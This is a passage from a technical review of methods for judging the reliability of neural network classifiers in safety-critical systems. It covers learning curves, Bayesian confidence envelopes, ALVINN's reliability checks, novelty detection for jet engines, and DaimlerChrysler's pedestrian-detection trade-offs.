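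### How much data is enough

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. More data should help if the curve is still falling steeply, but if it has flattened out, the developer needs better features or a different model. An assessor could use the curve instead of relying on the developers' vague assurance that they trained the network on as much data as they could get.

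Suppose the error is 40% with 1,000 examples, 34% with 2,000 and 31% with 4,000. The second doubling reduces the error by half as much as the first. If this pattern continues, the next doubling should bring the error down to 29.5%, and no amount of data would bring it below 28%. A team that needs an error of 25% would need to change the design, because more data would not be enough.

Such predictions are very sensitive to measurement errors. If the middle figure were 34.5% instead of 34%, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 24.9%, and the target would be just achievable. The confidence intervals on the Aston scores were several times wider than this half-point difference.

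The Aston curve had a further weakness. The training set sizes are exact halves, quarters and eighths of the total, which suggests that the researchers divided up individual regions rather than whole photographs. A set of 729 regions could then include some from almost every scene. If so, the curve shows the benefit of labelling more regions in the same photographs, but a developer usually wants to know the benefit of photographing more roads.

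The project also looked for a theoretical answer using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process places the prior directly on functions instead of on weights. Its covariance function, k(x, x′), specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related, usually based on the distance between the inputs. Under suitable priors, a multilayer perceptron approaches a Gaussian process as its number of hidden units increases, so the theory is somewhat relevant to networks too.

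For a task that involves predicting a number, the variance of the prediction at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the covariances between x and each training input, K contains the covariances among the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. With one training example, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance falls to 1 − 0.81/1.1 = 0.26 at a nearby input with a covariance of 0.9. At a distant input with a covariance of 0.1, it is still 0.99.

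This formula does not use the measured outputs, so a developer who knows the covariance function can estimate, before collecting any measurements, how the average error will fall as the training set grows. The exact average over all possible training sets is hard to calculate, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

Vivarelli (1998), in *Studies on the generalisation of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks*, investigated bounds on generalisation error to estimate how much data would guarantee a given level of performance. He examined how the bounds change with the smoothness of the function, the amount of noise, and the distance over which the function varies. He also explained that the error falls linearly at first because, while the examples are few and far apart, each one reduces the error in its own neighbourhood by about the same amount. Once the neighbourhoods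 overlap, additional examples reduce the error less.

In the same thesis, Vivarelli let the model learn which combinations of inputs matter, instead of only rescaling each input separately. In his simulations, this gave significantly better results and greatly reduced the number of input dimensions. A model with fewer input dimensions generally needs fewer examples to cover the space of inputs.

However, the guarantee depends on the assumed covariance function, and nobody knows the correct one for regions of road scenes. The formula above also does not apply directly to classification tasks such as labelling regions. Vivarelli studied the image networks by experiment, and the theory did not show how many photographs would be enough for British Aerospace's classifier.

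### Confidence envelopes at Exeter

A group at the University of Exeter, also funded by EPSRC, studied how a safety-critical system should use Bayesian confidence estimates. In *Bayesian Inductively Learned Modules for Safety Critical Systems*, Fieldsend, Bailey and colleagues (2003) compared several types of classifier, including radial basis function networks. The group then developed the approach with simpler models than neural networks.

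A common safeguard is to refuse to classify any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold such as 60%. In *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain* (2004), Bailey, Everson and colleagues argued that this discards useful information. For example, the safeguard treats two inputs alike if both have an average probability of 70% for class 1. But every sampled model may give 70% for one input, while for the other, seven models in ten are almost certain of class 1 and the other three are almost certain of class 2.

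Bailey and colleagues instead measured the proportion of sampled models that disagreed with the overall decision. If it exceeded a chosen limit, such as 1%, they marked the input as uncertain. They called the region of such inputs an uncertainty envelope.

They tried it on two sets of hospital records, with the task of predicting whether a patient with severe injuries would survive. The classifier made each prediction from the most similar patients in the training data, averaged over many settings of the model. With a limit of 1%, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

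| | Helicopter emergency patients | Severe cases from a national trauma database |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 158 | 1,091 |
| Wrong predictions in total | 30 | 140 |
| Marked as unsure | 16 | 101 |
| Wrong predictions among these | 4 | 43 |
| Wrong predictions among the rest | 26 of 142 (18.3%) | 97 of 990 (9.8%) |

For the national database, the method worked fairly well. The envelope caught 43 of the wrong predictions, whereas marking 101 patients at random would have caught about 13. For the helicopter patients, it did barely better than chance, catching 4 when a random choice would have caught about 3. Bailey and colleagues called this result "not encouraging" and proposed averaging over different types of model in future.

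Their experiment with artificial data shows a more basic limitation. They generated points from two overlapping classes, so that even a perfect classifier would get 9.3% of them wrong. As they added training data, the sampled models came to agree and fewer points were marked as unsure, but the proportion of points confidently misclassified approached 9.3%. The envelope detects doubt about which model is right, so it misses cases in which all the models agree but the features are not enough to determine the class. A safety-critical system would need to check the averaged probability as well.

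In the same experiment, the proportion of unsure points seemed to fall as a power of the number of training examples. Bailey and colleagues suggested extrapolating this trend to estimate how much data would bring the proportion close to zero. One advantage for an assessor is that counting disagreements does not require labels. But the method would show only when more data stops changing the models' decisions, which might still be wrong.

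The Exeter work extended to air traffic control. In *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2010) used data from the UK's National Air Traffic Services to predict short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close together. They used decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of yes-or-no questions, because experts can read them.

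The data consisted of 2,500 radar cycles, one every six seconds, of which 984 were labelled as alerts. Each cycle had 12 features, such as the distance between the aircraft and their velocities. In the first of five runs, the averaged trees misclassified 14.3% of the test cycles. They classified 62.8% correctly and with high confidence, meaning that at least 99% of the trees agreed. The other 22.9% were classified correctly but with lower confidence, so a system that acted only on high-confidence answers would have left many correct answers unused.

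Schetinin and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong answers were confident ones, which is the number an assessor would most want. Their test may also have been too easy. Each pair of aircraft contributed an average of about 40 cycles, and they do not say whether they kept all the cycles from one pair in the same half of the data. If they did not, the trees were partly tested on encounters also used in training.

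### When conditions change

All these confidence estimates depend on the model's assumptions. In *Bayesian approach for neural networks*, Lampinen and Vehtari (2001) included a symbol for these assumptions, H, in their equations as a reminder that every result is conditional on them. H includes the type of network and the noise model. Averaging over the weights accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not about H.

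For a road-scene classifier, one such assumption is that the relationship between features and classes stays the same. If fog makes distant buildings look like sky, a network trained only on clear images has no examples of this, and every plausible set of weights may give the same wrong label. Agreement among the sampled networks would then look like strong evidence that the label is right.

The Exeter group partly avoided this problem in the hospital study by giving distant training examples less influence, so that the class probabilities moved towards 50% for patients unlike any in the data. Averaging many multilayer perceptrons does not guarantee this shift towards 50%.

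## Detecting inputs the network was not trained for

Another safeguard is to check whether an input resembles the training data before relying on the network's output. If the input does not, the vehicle can slow down or return control to a person, regardless of that output. Some of the earliest work on such checks was for a van that steered itself.

### How ALVINN learned to steer

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a multilayer perceptron that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes an early version with 29 hidden units, trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. This version drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

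Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that differences between the generated and real images often led to poor driving. For example, a network trained on gently curving artificial roads had trouble with a sharp real curve. He therefore trained a smaller network on real images while a person drove. Its input was a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. These 960 values fed 5 hidden units, which fed a row of 30 output units. The middle of the row represented driving straight ahead, and outputs further to each side represented sharper turns. The network had 4,985 weights, including biases.

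The training target was a smooth hill of activity across the outputs, centred on the direction in which the person was steering:

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

Here dᵢ is the distance, in output units, between output i and the correct direction. If the correct direction lies halfway between two outputs, both have a target of 0.98, and the next outputs on each side have targets of 0.80, 0.54 and 0.29. To steer the van, the program found the most active output and used the centre of the hill of activation around it as the steering direction.

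A good driver stays near the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to return to it. To provide examples of this, the program shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 cm, up to seven steps each way, and corrected the steering direction to match, which produced 15 training images from each original. The program also kept a varied set of 200 recent images so that the network would not lose its ability to take bends during a long straight stretch. Training took about five minutes at 4 mph (6 km/h).

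Five minutes of driving usually covers only one kind of road, so Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. A control program then had to choose the right network for the road ahead and detect when none was suitable.

In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) at first chose between networks using a map that specified where to switch. This required a detailed map and an accurate vehicle position. Other researchers had trained an additional network to weight the outputs of several specialised ones, but its weights show only how suitable each network is compared with the others, so the system still combines their answers when all of them are unsuitable. Pomerleau therefore proposed two ways of scoring each network separately.

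### Checking the shape of the output

In output appearance reliability estimation, the program compares the actual outputs with an ideal hill. It finds the ideal hill that fits them best and then calculates

E = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ*)²

Here aᵢ is the weighted sum arriving at output unit i, and aᵢ* is the sum that would produce the ideal hill. The larger E is, the less reliable the steering direction should be.

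Pomerleau used the weighted sums instead of the final outputs because the S-shaped function at each unit compresses large values. With tanh, raising an output from 0.50 to 0.54 requires an increase of 0.055 in the weighted sum, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 requires 0.81, about 15 times as much. The first sign of trouble was often a flattening at the top of the hill, which hardly showed in the final outputs. Using the weighted sums raised the correlation between E and the network's steering error by 0.1 to 0.2.

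To measure that correlation, he had a person drive while the program recorded both the person's steering and the network's. The steering error was the difference between their turn curvatures. Over several trials on different kinds of road, the correlation between this error and E averaged 0.82.

The shape of the output could also show what kind of difficulty the network had met. At a fork, the outputs formed two hills, one for each branch. The control program treated the resulting jump in E as a sign that the van had reached a junction, and used a rough map to decide which hill to follow. The van completed a 400-metre course with three junctions this way. In another test, when the camera signal failed, the program switched smoothly from a network that used camera images to one that used laser images.

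The method depended heavily on the smooth hill of output activation. When Pomerleau trained networks to activate a single output for each direction, as a classifier does for each class, the correlation fell to about 0.3. He attributed this to neighbouring directions becoming separate classes, which the network had to distinguish by small details. A few pixels could then produce a clear answer even if the rest of the image did not support it. Other researchers had found that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits often classified random patterns as particular digits with high confidence.

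This suggests that region labelling, which also uses one output per class, may have the same problem. Checking whether such a network's output looks ideal is similar to checking whether its highest class probability is close to one. The common safeguard of refusing to classify an input when this probability is below a threshold may therefore miss many of the images that most need it.

Even with the smooth hill, an unfamiliar image could produce an output that looked normal. Pomerleau trained a network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lane markings and then showed it a road with a large gap in the right-hand line. The output was slightly closer to an ideal hill than the output for an ordinary road. Steering straight on was a reasonable response, but on a real road the gap might have been the exit the vehicle was supposed to take.

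### Rebuilding the image

Input reconstruction reliability estimation (IRRE) tests directly whether an image is unfamiliar. ALVINN's hidden units reduce 960 pixel values to 5 numbers, so they cannot preserve every detail of an arbitrary image. During training they come to represent the important features of the training images, such as the position and direction of the road edges. A program that rebuilds the image from these 5 numbers should therefore do well on a familiar road and badly on an unfamiliar scene.

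In his thesis, Pomerleau tried three ways of rebuilding the image. One of them, network inversion, adjusts the input values until the network's output matches the nearest ideal hill. But many different images call for the same steering direction. When he trained a network on two artificial roads that both required driving straight ahead, inversion produced an image of the two roads superimposed.

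Backdriving instead keeps the hidden values hⱼ fixed and runs the first layer of weights in reverse:

rᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ wⱼᵢhⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the reconstructed value of pixel i. Two images that need the same steering direction can now be told apart if they produce different hidden values. Ordinary training does not guarantee different hidden values, because a network trained only to steer can produce the same ones for both images.

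Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, solved this by adding 960 more outputs, one for each pixel, and training the network to reproduce its input as well as to steer. A network that reproduces its input is called an autoencoder. The hidden units then have to preserve some differences between images that don't affect the steering.

The program then calculates the correlation between the real image I and the rebuilt image R:

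ρ(I, R) = (mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

The first term is the average product of corresponding pixels, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in each image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ.

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, with values 0, 1, 1, 0 for a bright road between dark verges. The network rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2. The average product is 0.3, the means are 0.5 and 0.4, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.2, so ρ = (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 1. The reconstruction error is zero, although the rebuilt image has less contrast. If the real road is wider (1, 1, 1, 0) and the network still rebuilds the narrow road, ρ falls to 0.58 and the error rises to 0.42. Pomerleau chose this measure because brightness and contrast could differ between real and rebuilt images even when the road was familiar.

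He tested the method on a quarter-mile (400-metre) stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network's training images resembled the single-lane part. The thesis also tested the output-based check and backdriving on the same road, using one network trained only to steer and another trained to rebuild the image as well:

| Network | Check | Correlation with steering error |
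|---|---|---|
| Trained only to steer | Shape of the output | 0.87 |
| Trained only to steer | Image rebuilt by backdriving | 0.76 |
| Trained to steer and rebuild | Shape of the output | 0.90 |
| Trained to steer and rebuild | Image rebuilt by the extra outputs | 0.92 |

The difference between 0.90 and 0.92 on one stretch of road is too small to show that rebuilding the image works better. The choice of route probably also raised all the scores. The network steered well on the single-lane part and badly at the junction and on the two-lane part, so any measure that could distinguish the single-lane part from the rest would have correlated strongly with the steering error. Predicting mistakes on a single kind of road would have been a harder test.

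The correlation could also be high even if a few large steering errors occurred when the reconstruction error was low. To judge the check as a safeguard, an assessor would need to choose a threshold, then count the dangerous errors below it and the unnecessary alarms above it. Neither the paper nor the thesis reported these counts.

The method worked well enough to choose between networks. Pomerleau ran several at once and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. The van drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). Each error depends only on its own network, so a developer can add a network for a new kind of road without retraining the others. A high error from every network indicates that none of them is suitable. The program also drove the van more slowly when the error was high.

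The theory of autoencoders partly explains why this works. If the hidden units were linear, N of them would learn to represent the N directions in which the training images vary most, known as the principal components. No other N linear combinations of the pixels would allow a more accurate reconstruction of the training images. Images from a different kind of road vary in other directions, which the hidden units do not preserve. ALVINN's hidden units were nonlinear, but other researchers had found by experiment that networks with nonlinear hidden units behave similarly.

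Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, so a larger network trained on many kinds of scene might reconstruct an unfamiliar image accurately and still misinterpret it. The Aston network for labelling regions had 30 hidden units for 35 features, and an autoencoder with as many hidden units could preserve most of the information about almost any region. Pomerleau's 1994 journal article on the method, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving*, still presented it as suitable for a restricted class of multilayer perceptrons.

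Reconstructing the image could also interfere with steering, since the hidden units have to represent details that are irrelevant to steering. Pomerleau had seen no loss of performance. He suggested that separate hidden units for the two tasks would prevent the problem, but did not know whether the reconstruction error would then predict steering mistakes equally well. It probably would not, because it would no longer depend on the hidden units used to steer.

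### Modelling the density of the training inputs

A check for unfamiliar inputs can work without using the network. Bishop was at AEA Technology, later one of the Aston project's sponsors, when he studied a network for monitoring the flow of oil in pipelines that also carry other substances, such as water and gas. In *Neural network validation* (1993), he identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important potential source of error. His 1994 article, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, described a way to measure how novel an input is and related this measure to the reliability of the network's output.

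A network's output can be unreliable for inputs unlike its training examples, because training minimises the total error over those examples. A poor fit increases this total considerably where there are many examples, but the output has no effect on it where there are none, so training does not correct errors there. Novelty detection therefore models the probability density of the training inputs, p(x), and rejects any new input for which p(x) is below a threshold.

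Suppose the only feature is an image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, and that the training images have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. If brightness follows a Gaussian distribution, its density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − 120)²/(2 × 15²)) / (15√(2π))

The developer decides to reject 1% of images like those in the training set. In a Gaussian distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, which here means below 81 or above 159. The density at these limits, about 0.00096, becomes the threshold.

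| Average brightness | Density | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.0266 | Accept |
| 150 | 0.0036 | Accept |
| 165 | 0.0003 | Reject |
| 70 | 0.0001 | Reject |

ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so a rejection rate of 1% would produce an average of one false alarm every four seconds. The alarms would come in groups, because successive images are similar, but a vehicle could not stop for each of them.

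A developer can also derive the threshold from assumptions about the novel inputs. If a fraction P of all inputs are novel, and novel inputs have the same density c everywhere, Bayes' theorem makes an input more likely to be novel than ordinary when

p(x) < cP/(1 − P)

If 10% of images are novel and their brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 255, then c = 1/255 and the threshold is 0.00044. The program would reject images with a brightness below 77 or above 163, including about 0.4% of the ordinary ones. But nobody knows P or c. If the developer expects novel inputs to be rarer, the threshold falls and the program accepts stranger images.

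A single Gaussian is usually a poor model when there are several features. A mixture model adds several Gaussians together, each covering a different group of examples. The Parzen window method places a small Gaussian on each of the N training examples and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(−‖x − xₙ‖²/(2s²)) / (2πs²)^(D/2)

Here D is the number of features and s is the width of each Gaussian. If s is too small, almost every new input is far from all the training examples and looks novel. If s is too large, almost no input looks novel. The method resembles a radial basis function network, whose hidden units also respond weakly to inputs far from their centres, but it can monitor any type of network because it needs only the training inputs.

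### Jet engines with few examples of faults

At the University of Oxford, Lionel Tarassenko's group used novelty detection to look for faults directly. Rolls-Royce gives each new jet engine a vibration test before delivery. Engineers slowly take the engine from idle to full speed and back while sensors on the casing record the vibration. At each speed, they measure the strength of the vibration at a shaft's rotation frequency or a multiple of it. An unusual curve of strength against speed can reveal a fault such as an unbalanced shaft.

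An ordinary classifier would need many examples of each kind of fault, but there might be only one. The next engine could also have a fault that nobody had seen. The Oxford group's review, *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities*, explained that defining only what is normal avoids both problems.

Nairac, Townsend and colleagues (1999) described a system with several modules, two of which used neural network techniques. One measured how unusual the overall shape of a vibration curve was. The other used a multilayer perceptron to predict each point on the curve from the points before it, and reported a sudden change if the prediction error exceeded a threshold. This second module could therefore detect a jump that hardly affected the curve's overall shape.

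The study of curve shapes used vibration data from two-shaft Rolls-Royce Pegasus engines. Of these, 52 were normal and 33 had at least one unusual feature in their vibration. The researchers averaged each of three vibration curves within six speed ranges, which gave 18 numbers per engine. They used a clustering program to place four centres among the normal engines, and measured a new engine's novelty as its distance from the nearest centre divided by that centre's width.

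The scores of the normal and unusual engines hardly overlapped, but the researchers had used the same 52 normal engines to place the centres. Nairac and colleagues warned that the model might be overfitting with so few normal engines. A fairer test would use cross-validation, leaving out one normal engine at a time.

In *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*, Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues studied 162 engines of a different type, the RB211-535. They described each engine by the average strength of one vibration curve in each of ten speed ranges. They used 99 normal engines for training and held back another 40. Rolls-Royce experts had labelled the remaining 23 as having at least one abnormal feature.

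Their method, a support vector machine, looks for a boundary around the normal examples without estimating the density inside it. It measures the similarity of two engines x and y as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c)

where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score of a new engine is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training engines, minus a threshold:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − t

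A negative score means the engine is novel. The score resembles a Parzen window estimate, but the training procedure chooses the weights αᵢ, and many are usually zero. The examples with positive weights, called support vectors, lie on or outside the boundary. The developer also sets ν, the largest fraction of training examples that may fall outside the boundary.

With ν = 0.1, the results on the engines not used to fit the boundary were:

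| | Number of engines | Marked as novel | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal engines held back | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Abnormal engines | 23 | 21 | 2 |

The program missed 2 of the 23 abnormal engines, or 8.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 28%, so the detector could be anywhere from very good to mediocre.

Of the 40 held-back engines, 11 (27.5%) raised false alarms, although the setting allowed no more than 10% of the training engines outside the boundary. If the true rate for new engines had been 10%, the chance of 11 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 700. The boundary evidently fitted the training engines more closely than it fitted normal engines in general. Hayton and colleagues had also used the 40 held-back engines to choose c, so the test was not fully independent, and the rate for completely new engines could be even higher.

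Such a detector is less useful when faults are rare. Suppose 20 engines in every 1,000 are abnormal. At the rates in the study, the program would mark about 18 of these and also about 270 of the 980 normal ones, so only about 6% of the marked engines would be abnormal. This may be acceptable on a test bed, since the program also ranks the engines by novelty and engineers can examine the most unusual ones first. But a vehicle has to respond to an alarm within moments, without anyone to check whether it is false.

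Hayton and colleagues also tried using the abnormal engines in training. They placed the boundary between the normal engines and the average of 22 abnormal ones, tested it on the abnormal engine left out, and repeated this for each abnormal engine. This separated the two groups more clearly, though the improvement was smaller for normal engines held back from training than for those used in it. The researchers argued that an ordinary two-class classifier would be better if the known faults were representative of future ones, but chose not to train one because often they are not. Using only the average makes the boundary depend less on the details of particular faults.

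The group also used prediction to test for novelty in turbine data. They trained a network only on data from normal operation to predict one exhaust temperature reading from other readings and the engine speed. A large prediction error then indicated a possible fault. This method checks whether the measurements are consistent with one another, so it can detect an abnormal combination of readings even if each is within its usual range.

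### Why familiarity is not the same as reliability

Novelty detection cannot find mistakes on familiar inputs. The Aston network mislabelled 31% of the test regions, although the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. A good density model should accept most of those regions. Bayesian error bars may identify some of the mistakes that novelty detection misses, but not those that every plausible network makes with high confidence.

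A dangerous change can also be too small to lower the score much. Suppose half of ALVINN's 960 pixels show bright road and the other half dark verge, and the network rebuilds the scene perfectly. If a dark obstacle then covers 4 of the road pixels and the rebuilt image leaves it out, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.992. A threshold high enough to catch this would probably reject most ordinary images. ALVINN relied on a separate network, trained on laser range images, to avoid obstacles.

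Harmless changes in the input can greatly increase the reconstruction error. With backdriving, the error rose on a left turn sharper than most in the training set, although the network steered correctly. Pomerleau concluded that IRRE may underestimate reliability when the unfamiliar features do not matter, whereas checking the output may overestimate it on unfamiliar images. He suggested combining the two checks but did not report testing this. If the van slowed down whenever either check raised an alarm, it would miss fewer problems than with one check alone but have more false alarms.

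Density models also have both weaknesses. In the brightness example, a foggy image with an average brightness of 130 would pass easily, even if most of the road were invisible, while a clear image with an average brightness of 165 would fail. Adding features for contrast and texture should help with the fog, but each added feature makes the density harder to estimate.

Dividing each of the 35 Aston features into only two ranges gives about 34 billion combinations, and the training set had 5,832 regions. Almost all the combinations would contain no training examples, including many that are normal. Even the ten numbers used for the RB211-535 engines give 1,024 combinations, far more than the 99 training engines could cover. The model therefore has to rely on assumptions about the gaps between examples, and its score for an unusual input may depend mainly on those assumptions.

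High density can also mislead when there are many features. Suppose the 35 features are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every feature equals its average, but almost no real example is close to that point. The squared distance from it averages 35, and at that distance the density is about one forty-millionth of its peak. An input that is average in every feature would receive the best possible score, even though it might not resemble anything in the training data. With whole images, that input could be a blurred average of all the training scenes.

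Testing each feature separately is easier, but the false alarms accumulate. If each of 35 independent checks rejects 1% of ordinary inputs, about 30% of those inputs fail at least one check. Such checks also miss unusual combinations of normal values, such as a sky-coloured region at the bottom of the frame.

The Lloyd's Register guidelines called for developers to monitor for novel inputs, but an assessor also needs evidence that the monitor works. The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate, because ordinary images are plentiful. If about 3,000 independent ordinary images produced no alarm, the calculation for testing without failures would support a false alarm rate below one in a thousand. A tester would need a representative sample of novel inputs to estimate how often the monitor misses one. The 23 abnormal engines had problems that experts could already recognise,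 so a good score on them is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a fault nobody has yet seen.

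## Missed and false detections in DaimlerChrysler's pedestrian recognition

A vehicle's main recognition task also involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. Researchers at the German carmaker Daimler-Benz, which became DaimlerChrysler in 1998, trained classifiers to recognise traffic signs, other vehicles and pedestrians from a moving car. They counted both kinds of error on recordings of real traffic.

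In *Autonomous Driving approaches Downtown*, Franke, Gavrila and colleagues (1999) described the company's test car, the Urban Traffic Assistant, which was designed to follow the vehicle ahead through a city. The driver decided when to activate the system, and it returned control at a stop sign or when the car was first in line at a red light. The car could already recognise traffic lights, signs and overtaking vehicles, but pedestrian recognition was still in development.

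### Proposing and checking candidates

British Aerospace's classifier labelled every region of an image. The Daimler researchers often used two steps instead. A fast detection step picked out parts of the image that might contain the object, using shape, colour, motion or the distance measured by a pair of cameras. A classifier then accepted or rejected each candidate. The researchers called the class of rejected candidates "garbage".

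To find traffic lights, for example, the program looked for red, yellow or green blobs of a plausible size. It cut out the area around each one, including the dark housing, and passed it to a neural network. Franke and colleagues reported a recognition rate above 90% and a false positive rate below 2%, but did not state what the 2% was a fraction of. If it was the share of blobs that were not traffic lights but that the network accepted, and each image contained five such blobs, a 2% rate would produce 1,440 false detections an hour at the program's speed of four images a second.

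A pedestrian that the detection step misses never reaches the classifier, so the misses from both steps add up. In *Pedestrian Detection from a Moving Vehicle*, Gavrila measured the two steps separately. His detection step compared pedestrian outlines with the edges in the image, using the average distance from each point of the outline to the nearest edge. The program had about 900 outlines at each of five sizes. It grouped similar outlines, tested a representative of each group first, and skipped the rest of the group if the match was poor.

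On 900 images in which the pedestrians were not significantly obscured, this step found 60% to 90% of them and made a handful of false detections per image. A radial basis function network then rejected about 90% of the false detections, but also 15% of the pedestrians the first step had found. Together, the two steps therefore found 51% to 77% of the pedestrians. If a handful means five, about one false detection remained in every two images.

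This type of network responds weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so it tends to reject them. This helps it reject an unfamiliar kind of litter bin, but it can also make it miss a person in an unusual pose.

### Networks with local receptive fields

An ordinary multilayer perceptron connects every hidden unit to every pixel, which requires a great many weights. Wöhler, Kreßel and colleagues (1999), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Local Processing*, instead connected each hidden unit to a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. A group of hidden units, each looking at a different patch, shares the same weights. For a single image, the response of the unit in row j and column i of the group is

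hᵢⱼ = tanh(Σₘ Σₙ rₘₙ B(D(i − 1) + m, D(j − 1) + n) − θ)

Here B(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, rₘₙ are the shared weights, D is the number of pixels between neighbouring patches, and θ is a threshold. In a 6 by 6 pixel image, 4 by 4 pixel patches spaced two pixels apart fit in four positions, so the group has four hidden units but only 16 weights and one threshold. Training turns the shared weights into a filter that responds to a particular local pattern, such as a diagonal edge, wherever it appears.

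A time-delay neural network extends the patches over several successive images, so it can also learn patterns of movement. Wöhler and his co-authors applied one to the legs of people walking across the camera's view. Each input was a sequence of eight images of 24 by 24 pixels, or 4,608 values. Each patch measured 9 by 9 pixels and covered five images. The network had two groups of 64 hidden units, which used 812 shared weights and thresholds in total. Connecting all 128 hidden units to every input value would have required about 590,000.

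A network with fewer weights can be trained on fewer examples. The researchers trained on 3,926 examples of pedestrians and 4,426 of garbage, and tested on another 1,000 of pedestrians and 1,200 of garbage. Even if the network rejected all 1,200 garbage test examples, the researchers could claim, with 95% confidence, only that it accepts fewer than 0.25% of such candidates.

In *Pedestrian recognition by classification of image sequences*, Wöhler, Kressel and Anlauf (2000) compared this local processing with support vector machines that used the complete sequences or a summary of them. The local methods recognised pedestrians more accurately and needed as little as a ten-thousandth of the memory. In *An adaptable time-delay neural-network algorithm for image sequence analysis*, Wöhler and Anlauf (1999) set the number of images each patch covers automatically during training, so developers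 did not have to adjust it by hand.

However, a network trained only on people walking across the camera's view has a narrow specification. Its training set has no examples of someone standing at the kerb or walking towards the car, so an assessor would need separate evidence for these cases.

### Setting the threshold

A developer has to choose a threshold to turn a network's outputs into decisions. Suppose a test has 100 pedestrians and 10,000 garbage candidates. With a low threshold, the network might accept 90 pedestrians and 200 garbage candidates, so only 31% of its detections are correct. Raising the threshold might reduce these numbers to 70 and 20, so that 78% of the detections are correct but the network misses 30 pedestrians instead of 10. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the rates of missed pedestrians and accepted garbage candidates at every threshold.

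Wöhler, Schürmann and Anlauf (1999), in *Segmentation-Free Detection of Overtaking Vehicles with a Two-Stage Time Delay Neural Network*, trained a network with one output for an overtaking vehicle, ω₁, and one for garbage, ω₂. It reported a vehicle when

qω₁ > ω₂

If the outputs add up to one, this is the same as requiring ω₁ to exceed 1/(1 + q). A q of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a q of 10 gives the 9% threshold calculated earlier for a miss ten times as harmful as a false alarm. But the researchers noted that the outputs would be true probabilities only with an infinite training set.

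Kressel, Lindner and colleagues (1999), in *Hypothesis verification based on classification at unequal error rates*, accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms. For traffic signs, they achieved a false positive rate below 0.5% while rejecting 5% of the real signs as garbage. They considered this tolerable because the system bases its decision on all the images recorded as the car passes a sign, so it can still recognise a sign that it misses in some of them. They also warned that candidates may be unlike anything in the training data, although classification theory usually assumes that every input belongs to a known class.

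The same setting would be harder to justify for pedestrians, because missing one can be fatal. Yet a low threshold could make the car brake hard for no reason, which can also cause an accident. More false alarms are probably acceptable in a system that only warns the driver than in one that brakes.

### Decisions over several images

Wöhler and his co-authors tested their overtaking detector more independently than the Aston group tested its network. They recorded the test data, which contained 150 complete overtakings, several months after the training data, on different motorways and in different weather. More complex classifiers did worse on the test data, which the researchers attributed to systematic differences between the two sets of recordings. A random split of one set of recordings would probably have hidden this problem.

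The network examined a new one-second sequence four times a second. It often missed the beginning or end of an overtaking but detected most vehicles at least once or twice as they passed. The researchers therefore added a second classifier, which looked for a characteristic rise and fall in the network's outputs over eight time steps. This reduced the false positive rate about tenfold for the same share of overtakings detected.

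They defined that rate as the share of vehicle-free time during which the system wrongly reported a vehicle. A rate of 1% means 36 seconds of false detection in an hour without overtaking vehicles. This could be one long error or 36 one-second errors, and the difference matters if the car reacts to each new detection.

Waiting for more images also takes time. At four steps per second, eight steps take two seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 17 metres. That delay may be acceptable when the car is choosing a new vehicle to follow, but probably not when someone steps into the road.

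### The PROTECTOR drives in Aachen

DaimlerChrysler ran its most detailed pedestrian test on a system called PROTECTOR. *Multi-cue Pedestrian Detection and Tracking from a Moving Vehicle* (Gavrila and Munder, 2007) describes the system's five stages. First, two cameras find objects at plausible distances. Second, the program compares the objects' edges with outlines of pedestrians. Third, neural networks with local receptive fields accept or reject each candidate. The fourth stage uses the matched outline to check that the candidate's pixels are at the expected distance, which removes detections that are mostly background. Finally, a tracking program links detections from successive frames.

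Gavrila and Munder chose these networks over a support vector machine because the two were about equally accurate but the support vector machine required several times as much computation. They trained several networks, each giving more weight to examples of a particular group of body poses, and combined their outputs:

F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

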